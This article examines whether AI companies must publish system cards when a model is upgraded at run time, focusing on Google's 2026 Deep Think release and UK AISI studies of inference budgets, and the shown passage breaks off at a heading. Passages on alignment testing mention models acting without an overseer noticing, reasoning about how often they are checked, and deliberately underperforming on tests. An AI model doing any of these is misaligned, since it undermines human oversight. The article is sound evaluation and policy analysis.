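# Must AI companies publish safety documents when they upgrade a model at run time? The duties, and the case for and against system cards

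## What is a system card, and what counts as a runtime upgrade?

A system card is a developer's report on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, how the developer tested it for safety, what risks remain and what safeguards are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish one alongside each major model. A runtime upgrade makes a released model more capable without retraining it, for instance by letting it compute for longer on each question or connecting it to new tools.

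In February 2026, Google released a much stronger version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models for hard problems, without publishing a separate system card for it. Whether Google had a duty to publish one depends partly on rules and partly on the more basic and difficult question of whether the upgraded product was still the model Google had already tested.

### From model cards to system cards

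The system card began as a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany every released machine-learning model. The main concern was bias, since commercial face-recognition systems had made more errors on darker-skinned women and people discovered this only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections, running from the developer's name and the model's version to its intended uses, test data and ethical considerations. Developers were to break down test results by age, race, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. They were also to list unsuitable uses, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. Each card was to state how the model's version differed from earlier ones, so that users could match known bugs to the right version. The paper's two sample cards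 described single-purpose models, a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments.

The word "system" in "system card" came from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed an overview of a whole system: its components, how they interact, and how they use people's data. Meta presented the idea to the public in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), with products such as ranking and recommendation in mind. Two months later, OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2, with the file name "system-card". The *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to that document.

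System cards took roughly their present form with GPT-4 in March 2023. The new card was 60 pages long, according to a LessWrong thread titled *GPT-4*. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* still covered bias, but also weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the possibility that the model might copy itself and gather resources on its own. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that the document often treats the whole system as its subject, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. On that reading, a card describes the product people use, and the trained model is only one part of it. Among other things, OpenAI left out GPT-4's ability to read images, which it later covered in a separate card, the *GPT-4V System Card* (2023). This was an early precedent for publishing a second card when a company made available a new capability of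 a model that already had one.

The terms "model card" and "system card" still overlap. Google still titles its documents "model cards". In the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry corrects a mention of "model card" to "system card", but a later entry refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

### Inside one card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is nine pages long and has all the usual parts. It opens with basic facts (the kinds of input the model accepts and the products that contain it) and the model's intended uses, which are advanced coding, long documents, algorithm development, and "agentic" work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps.

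The everyday safety tests come next. They check whether the model produces hateful, sexual or otherwise prohibited content, and whether it refuses harmless requests. Google gives the results only as differences from the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, and no score moved by more than 0.33 percentage points. Staff manually reviewed the flagged losses and judged nearly all of them false alarms or minor. Specialist teams from outside the development group also deliberately attacked the model, a practice known as red teaming.

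The tests for dangerous capabilities concern rarer and much worse outcomes. Google tested four areas:

- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gave accurate and usable information, but not instructions complete enough for the critical stages.
- On cyberattacks, it did better than Gemini 3 Pro.
- On manipulation, it raised the odds of changing someone's belief to as much as 3.6 times those of a comparison without AI, the same figure as for Gemini 3 Pro.
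- On machine-learning research, it scored 1.27 on a scale normalised against human-written solutions, up from 1.04. In one task it cut the running time of a script from 300 seconds to 47, where the human solution took 94.

Alignment tests instead check whether the model might work against the people who control it. Google tests whether the model is able to act without an overseer noticing, and whether it can work out facts about its own situation and use them. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges about its own situation that no earlier model had solved consistently, but was erratic on the rest. Other developers also measure a model's inclination to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own work, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

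Google's nine pages cover safeguards only briefly because they refer readers to the documents for Gemini 3 Pro. Companies often rely on earlier documents in this way. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives a fuller account, listing training and filters that block dangerous answers, automated review of usage backed by human review, the closing of abusive accounts, and red teams that keep trying to break these safeguards.

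The last part of the card states whether the model has reached the "critical capability level" that Google names for each danger. At that level, a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any of these levels. In cybersecurity it had passed the lower "alert threshold", which signals that the critical level may be near, and Google ran extra cybersecurity tests with and without Deep Think mode.

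### Frameworks and risk reports

The levels in that verdict come from a separate document, Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first released in May 2024. A safety framework is a standing policy, written before any particular release, that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, when it tests, and what it does if it finds them. One of Google's levels describes a model that could help poorly resourced attackers enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The alert thresholds provide a buffer. If a model stays below one, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in the Astra card that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which meant the company had to have safeguards in place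 even for its own internal use of the model.

A risk report, by contrast, assesses the dangers from all of a company's models at intervals, whether or not a release is due. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", where it had previously written "very low". The card cites the company's August 2026 Risk Report for the reason, which is that Anthropic had become less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. But a risk report can also cover a single model. In February 2026 Anthropic published a "Sabotage Risk Report" about Claude Opus 4.6 and added links to it in that model's system card.

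### What happens when a model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. It produces them one at a time, and each requires a calculation with the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. Training sets these numbers, and answering a question does not change them.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer. Every token takes some, so the number of tokens is a fair proxy for it, and companies charge by the token. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), from the technology site TecAdmin, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens of output. At that price, a short reply of 1,000 tokens costs four cents. If the same model, with its weights unchanged, first writes 100,000 tokens of working, the reply costs about four dollars, and ten such attempts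 cost about forty.

Most of that extra work is reasoning. Developers now train models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before replying. During these steps, the model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A reasoning effort setting controls roughly how much of this the model does. An inference budget is a firmer limit on the tokens, money or time a task may use. Readers need to know the budget to interpret a test result, but it is easy to misreport. Anthropic had to correct "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

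Another way to use inference compute is to make parallel attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a problem that the model solves only 5% of the time, ten tries give a 40% chance and fifty give 92%. These figures are somewhat high, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that misreads a problem once tends to misread it again. Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. That is simple in a hacking exercise, where the attacker either finds the hidden file or does not, but there is no such check for a business plan or a historical essay. Google scored the Deep Think cyber tests by counting a challenge as solved if any one of up to 50 attempts succeeded.

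A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It can split a large task into parts, start parallel attempts, keep notes between steps, compare the results and choose one. It also passes the model's requests to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. These tools can matter as much as the model's skill. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI warned that people could try to identify private individuals by giving the model outside data, a danger that comes from combining the two.

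### Five kinds of change

It is useful to sort upgrades by how deeply they reach into the model.

| Change | What the developer does | Effect on the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Trains a model from scratch | All new | GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 |
| Further training | Continues to train an existing model | Altered | The tuning that made GPT-4 more helpful and less harmful before launch |
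| Higher inference budget | Allows more tokens, more time or more parallel attempts | None | An unlimited token budget in place of a limit of one million |
| Better scaffold | Rewrites the software around the model | None | OpenAI's 2026 update of the harness for Codex, its coding agent |
| New tools or wider access | Connects the model to code, data or the web, or relaxes restrictions on its use | None | Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Claude Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards |

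A pure runtime upgrade involves only a bigger budget, a better scaffold or new tools and access. The table orders changes by depth, which doesn't indicate how much capability each one adds. In the conclusion to its 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI warned developers to plan for "capability jumps in the same base model" from fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its steps and leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI wanted safety tests to account for both.

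Actual releases tend to mix the categories. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits a faster way of operating a computer to the new model and the new Codex harness together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes the model as "natively trained" to use compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working on one task after it has filled its working memory. That change is therefore at least partly in the weights, although compaction may seem like a function of the scaffold.

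### Why product names are a poor guide

A product's name doesn't reliably show what has changed. A new name may refer to an existing model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most of the major cards, points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November 2026 versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that it documented in September 2026, run on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI covered them in an appendix to the Astra card. Products can also change while keeping the same name, as did the two models in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update.

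Deep Think is the most instructive case because it involved further training as well as a higher inference budget, although its name suggests a setting that only makes an existing model think harder. It works partly through parallel thinking. In the August 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google DeepMind called it "an enhanced reasoning model" and disclosed additional training with new reinforcement learning techniques that draw on data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and adjusts its weights accordingly.

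The card also mentions a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, to which Google "provided access". The phrase appears under training data, but it could equally describe material that the model consults while answering. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 60.7%, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not separate the effect of the training from that of the parallel thinking.

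Even the version that Google tested for dangerous capabilities differed from the one it released. It had a slightly different prompt to guide its thinking and a different technical setup for long answers. Google did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, which is plausible for small adjustments, but it had to consider the runtime layer as well as the weights to make that judgement.

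With Gemini 3, Google presented Deep Think more clearly as a mode. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) told subscribers to select "Deep Think" in the prompt bar and Gemini 3 Pro in the model menu. She attributed Deep Think's results to parallel reasoning that built on the Gemini 2.5 variants, and did not say whether Google had trained Gemini 3 Pro further to produce them.

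## What happened when Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026?

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, could use it in the Gemini app the same day. For the first time, Google also gave selected researchers, engineers and companies access to Deep Think through its API, which lets outside software send questions to a model. Li's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications* described it as a tool for scientists and engineers, as Google did.

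The announcement, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, opens with examples from early users. Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, used the mode to review a technical paper, and it found a logical flaw that human reviewers had missed. A laboratory at Duke University used it to design a recipe for growing thin crystal films. Google then gave test scores, including 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that involve working out an unfamiliar rule; 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam; and a rating of 3455 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The announcement does not mention safety tests, and Google did not name the model that the new version ran on.

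Google DeepMind later set the scores beside those of Gemini 3 Pro, the model it had released in November 2025, on a product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*:

| Benchmark | Subject | Gemini 3 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 31.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | Expert knowledge | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2512 | 3455 |
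| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Mathematics | 14.3% | 81.5% |
| International Physics Olympiad 2025 (theory) | Physics | 76.3% | 87.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Condensed matter physics | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions that include images | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The Codeforces figures are Elo ratings, as used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 943 points higher should win more than 99% of the time. But the upgrade added only half a point on MMMU-Pro, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* took as a sign that Google had concentrated on abstract reasoning rather than vision.

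Google published a technical document that month, but it covered only the benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the Codeforces rating is based on 222 problems, with one attempt at each, and that independent experts checked the answers to the mathematics olympiad over four runs. For the condensed matter test, Google counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The document does not give the tokens or money that Deep Think used per question, so readers could not tell how much of the improvement came from extra computation.

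### The missing card and Google's reply

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. He wrote that, given the jump in capabilities, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He also objected that companies that disclose nothing are treated more leniently than companies that disclose risks.

He had some reason to expect a card. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. That November, before releasing the first Gemini 3 version of the mode, Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving safety testers access before subscribers. The February upgrade scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro, so it seemed to call for at least as much testing and documentation.

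Google had also been late before, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in spring 2025. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published a card. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published a system card late, weeks after it released its Deep Research product.

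The best account of Google's 2026 reply is Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. According to him, Google corrected its first statement and ultimately said that the new Deep Think's extra capability triggered no requirement under its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the delay and the claim that they were optional "unacceptable".

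This is a paraphrase, and Mowshowitz doesn't say what was wrong with the first statement or why Google thought the framework did not apply. Google may have meant that a new way of running a model never needs a fresh assessment, which would exempt every runtime upgrade, however powerful. Or it may have meant that this gain was too small, or of the wrong kind, to count. The second claim is much narrower and isn't absurd, since a model can get far better at puzzles and contest mathematics without becoming much more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. But Google would need test results to support it, and by 12 February it had published none.

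### The model underneath

For about a week, much of the argument rested on the mistaken belief, held by Mowshowitz and others, that the upgrade was Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also compared the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro. He suggested that if developers had been testing models with large inference budgets all along, the release would probably have made little difference to safety, beyond giving casual users a good scaffold.

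The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the company described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" that had made the Deep Think results possible. On the product page, Google DeepMind states that Deep Think runs on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it lists the February scores under the name "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think". Google has therefore confirmed the link that Mowshowitz reported.

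Google has not confirmed that Deep Think was *only* a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz calls it a "runtime configuration" of that model, which would mean identical weights. Google calls it a "specialized reasoning mode", which is compatible with that description but doesn't confirm it. The 2.5 version involved additional reinforcement learning, and the 2026 version may have too. Google also has not described the scaffold or said whether the Gemini 3.1 Pro that developers received was exactly the version running inside Deep Think a week earlier.

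Google DeepMind also does not explain what it changed to make Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the model card, it states that the model builds on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. Further training is the most likely explanation for an improvement of this size in the standard model, which would put Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second row of the table of changes in the previous section. Either way, the product that subscribers received on 12 February contained a model that Google had neither announced nor documented.

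The scaffold interpretation has still persisted. Brown returned to the case in a June 2026 essay on inference budgets. A summary by the technology outlet Machine Heart, *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI's Real Upper Limit?*, presents Deep Think as an example of strong results from a high budget, released without a safety report, and does not mention the new model. The example fits Brown's wider argument, which he also made in a 2026 talk, that safety frameworks should account for heavy use of inference compute (Brown, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*). But it is less clear-cut than it looks, because the model had changed as well as the budget.

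### How much of the gain came from the new model?

ARC-AGI-2 scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the Deep Think mode. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and the upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%. Of the total rise of 53.5 percentage points, the new standard model accounts for about 86% (46 points) and Deep Think for about 14% (7.5 points).

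Percentage points somewhat understate the mode's contribution, because a model that already solves most of the puzzles has little room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 22.9% of the puzzles and Deep Think on 15.4%, so the mode removed about a third of the remaining failures. The new model had removed about two-thirds of its predecessor's failures. By this measure, Deep Think's effect was substantial, though still much smaller than the new model's.

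The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is split more evenly. Briefly's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro, says it's better at complex problem-solving* lists a score of 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, between Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% and Deep Think's 48.4%. The new model contributed 6.9 points of the 10.9-point gain, or about 63%, and Deep Think contributed the other 4.

| Benchmark | Total gain over Gemini 3 Pro | From Gemini 3.1 Pro | From Deep Think |
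|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 53.5 points | 46.0 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 10.9 points | 6.9 | 4.0 |

The ARC-AGI-2 estimate is more reliable because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified the scores. For Humanity's Last Exam, Google took Gemini 3 Pro's score from a public leaderboard and computed Deep Think's itself, so a difference of a point or two may mean little. Both estimates also include only what Deep Think added to the newer model. It might have added more to Gemini 3 Pro, which left more puzzles unsolved. If Google trained Deep Think further, part of the last column also reflects that training.

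Even so, a bigger inference budget is probably not the main reason for the ARC-AGI-2 figures. The standard Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% at $0.96 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Nobody outside Google could have built the new Deep Think by putting a scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they didn't yet have that model. This undermines the most natural defence of the release, which is that Google had merely packaged an existing model in a way that outsiders could have copied.

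### What the safety tests found

The tests Google had promised are presumably those in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also published in February. The card contains what Google DeepMind calls a full evaluation under its framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". The evaluation covers five areas. Google reports results only with Deep Think on for four of them, and compares the model with and without the mode for the fifth, cybersecurity.

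| Area | Mode | Main finding | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Deep Think | Accurate and usable information, but too little detail on the critical stages | Below |
| Cybersecurity | Both | Standard mode better than Gemini 3 Pro; Deep Think no better than standard mode | Above |
| Manipulation | Deep Think | Odds of changing a belief up to 3.6 times those of a comparison without AI, the same as Gemini 3 Pro | Below |
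| Machine-learning research | Deep Think | 1.27 on RE-Bench, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro | Below |
| Misalignment | Deep Think | Stealth similar to Gemini 3 Pro; better awareness of its own situation, but inconsistent | Below |

The model did not reach a critical capability level in any area. Mowshowitz writes that it reached several alert thresholds, but Google reports only the cybersecurity one in the card, and Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that threshold.

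Google judged the weapons result by how much the model would help attackers with low to medium resources, and it kept its safeguards in this area even though the model stayed below the alert threshold. On manipulation, the maximum stayed at 3.6, which is mildly reassuring because the model had become far better at puzzles without becoming measurably more persuasive on this test.

The largest measured gain was in machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks scored against human solutions, the average score rose by about 22% to 1.27. Google based its verdict on this average across all tasks, which stayed below the alert threshold. It did not publish the threshold's value, so readers can't tell how close the score came to it.

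On misalignment, an area Google labels exploratory, the model was about as capable as Gemini 3 Pro of stealth, meaning acting without an overseer noticing. The three challenges about its own situation that it now solved almost every time are called "max tokens", "context size mod" and "oversight frequency", which suggests that they concern its operating limits and how often someone checks on it.

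Cybersecurity is the most informative part because it is the only area in which Google isolates the effect of Deep Think. The first of two findings is that Deep Think did "considerably worse" than the standard mode once Google took the cost of inference into account. Cost matters because Google DeepMind looks at how far a model could reduce the cost of serious cyberattacks, as it explains in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

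A stronger mode could still be worse by this measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that the standard mode completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts at $1 per attempt, so each success costs $5 on average. If Deep Think completed the same task in 40% of attempts but cost $10 per attempt, each success would cost $25 on average. An attacker on a budget would then do better to run the standard mode repeatedly.

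Google DeepMind's second, stronger finding was that Deep Think showed no sign of being more capable at cyber tasks than the standard mode, even at high levels of inference. The mode was more expensive, and the tests did not show that even a well-funded attacker would gain from using it. This is evidence in Google's favour, but it consists of only two sentences in a table, and Google does not disclose how much computation counted as "high", how many challenges it used or what the scores were.

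The cybersecurity result does not carry over to the other four areas. Mowshowitz concludes from Google's tests that Deep Think doesn't look more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once the added cost is taken into account. That is right for cybersecurity, but in the other areas Google published no results without Deep Think to compare against. The rise on RE-Bench, for instance, could have come mostly from the new model, as it did on ARC-AGI-2, or Deep Think could have contributed a good deal. The tests do show, perhaps more usefully, that the model stayed below every critical level with Deep Think switched on.

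### What Google left unpublished

The card does not mention the 12 February release or give dates for the tests. If Google finished the tests before that day, it knew at release that the new Deep Think was below its critical levels, and only delayed telling the public. If not, subscribers had access to the model before Google had finished assessing it. Google reportedly said that it had run extra tests, which fits the first possibility better but doesn't prove it.

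Google also describes the evaluation in the card as "following" its framework's protocols, although it had reportedly said that the framework did not require an evaluation for Deep Think. The two positions are consistent if Google believed that it had to evaluate Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a new model, but not Deep Think, as a mode. But the public first got to use Gemini 3.1 Pro through Deep Think, so on that view the evaluation was already due when the upgraded mode came out.

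In July 2026, five months after the upgrade, Google DeepMind's website still listed a full safety report only for the older model, Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz thought the summary in the card was far better than nothing, but "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be among the best in the world.

Google published much more with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. The model card was 14 pages long and the accompanying safety and security report was 217, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. That report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has separate sections on how Google drew out the model's full abilities, tests by independent outsiders, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed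 in them.

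## How much more capable can a model become at run time?

Extra computation at run time greatly improves a model's results on some tasks and barely changes them on others. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could reliably complete. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. On a set of hard medical questions, however, AISI found that models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times larger than usual. Much of the difference depends on whether the model, or the software around it, can identify a correct answer.

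### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more computation is to try a task repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that solves a task 2% of the time therefore has a roughly even chance of solving it at least once in 35 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. Returns then fall quickly, with a second hundred attempts adding less than 12 percentage points.

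The formula applies to a single task, and using it on a benchmark average can mislead. A model that averages 2% might solve every task occasionally, in which case 100 attempts would raise its score a lot. Or it might always solve the same 2% of tasks and never the rest, in which case more attempts would leave its score at 2%. Most benchmarks fall between these cases.

Without a way to recognise the right answer, most of that gain disappears. Picking one of the 100 answers at random is no more likely to give a correct one than asking the model once. A majority vote can help, but when the model is right only 2% of the time, it works only if no single wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

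### Longer reasoning and teams of agents

A model can also spend its tokens on one long attempt, in which each step builds on what it has already learned. This helps largely because the model can catch its mistakes. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the task in only 19% of attempts. If it uses extra tokens to check its work and repairs half its errors, it will get each step right 97.5% of the time and complete the task in 44% of attempts. Short attempts that each stopped before step 32 would never complete the task, however many the model made.

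During a long attempt, a model can keep only so much text in working memory, so it has to rely on notes or summaries, which may omit something important. It can also pursue a bad idea for a very long time.

A multi-agent scaffold combines the two methods. Suppose someone asks it to find security flaws in a program of 200 files. One copy of the model might divide the files among 20 others, each of which starts with an empty working memory and reads ten files closely. Another copy then tries to exploit each flaw they report and discards any it can't exploit, which provides the check that repeated attempts need. If each reader uses 500,000 tokens, the reading takes 10 million tokens, but because the readers work at the same time, it lasts only as long as the slowest reader takes. The readers may all miss a flaw that depends on two files assigned to different readers, and copies of the same model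 tend to miss the same things.

### Twelve models at large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the first two methods, repeated attempts and longer reasoning, by giving models much larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks across several fields. The main experiment ran six models on five of these benchmarks: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the researchers reused earlier AISI results, which brought the total to 12 models.

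All six models worked in the same simple scaffold, with between 5 million and 30 million tokens for each attempt. When a model's working memory passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with the model's own summary of them. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the researchers stopped it if it kept repeating itself. Each model made five attempts at every task in which it was told whether each answer was right, and five in which it received only an acknowledgement.

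| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks in a computer's command line | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
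| HealthBench Hard | Medical advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The table shows very small gains on the two software benchmarks because it includes only improvement beyond the budgets used in published tests, which already allow up to 7.3 million or 16 million tokens. Most of the improvement came at smaller budgets. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A company that moved a product from a small budget to a large one could therefore make it much better at programming, even though researchers who already test at large budgets would see little change.

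Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, including one the model later abandoned. Models replaced good answers with worse ones, particularly on the medical questions.

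The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, presumably because hard mathematics problems need sustained work. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long attempt. If this pattern holds for Google's models, modes that rely on parallel thinking, such as Deep Think, will add less as the underlying models improve.

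### Why small budgets understate newer models

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that as models advance, tests with a fixed token budget can increasingly understate what they can do. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that had enough tasks to compare. On the cyber challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so two models that score similarly with a small budget may score very differently with a large one. The conclusion applies much less to the other three benchmarks, where the gain from extra tokens had little to do with a model's release date.

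The study probably understates what a determined user could achieve, since the researchers used one simple scaffold and did not tune it to each benchmark. The mathematics result is less reliable because it rests on 12 problems, some of which may have been in newer models' training data.

Readers usually can't correct for a small token budget because published accounts often omit it. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published accounts of tests on these benchmarks and found that 42 didn't state a token budget. They list Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro among those that didn't.

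### Hacking with 100 million tokens

Larger budgets have most clearly increased a dangerous capability in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments in which AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, raised models' token budgets on "capture the flag" challenges. In these challenges, a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

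A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. It estimates that a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

The token budget affects AISI's main measure of progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when its budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the best models, the same increase raised the estimate from 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is an uncertain extrapolation, because the longest task in the set took 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI says in the same post that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token limit, because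 the models succeeded too often.

AISI allows even larger budgets in its "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack in many linked steps. In one range, The Last Ones, the model starts inside a company's network and must steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

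In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones and averaged 22 steps. It was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as well as a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI pointed out that capability can jump sharply without the release of a new model.

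But a large token budget could not make up for a weak model. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, stopped improving on The Last Ones at a low level, well before it ran out of tokens.

The newest results, from December 2026, come from a harder range called Zero Energy, where AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because these figures compare different models, they do not show how much a larger budget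 helps.

### Do the gains level off?

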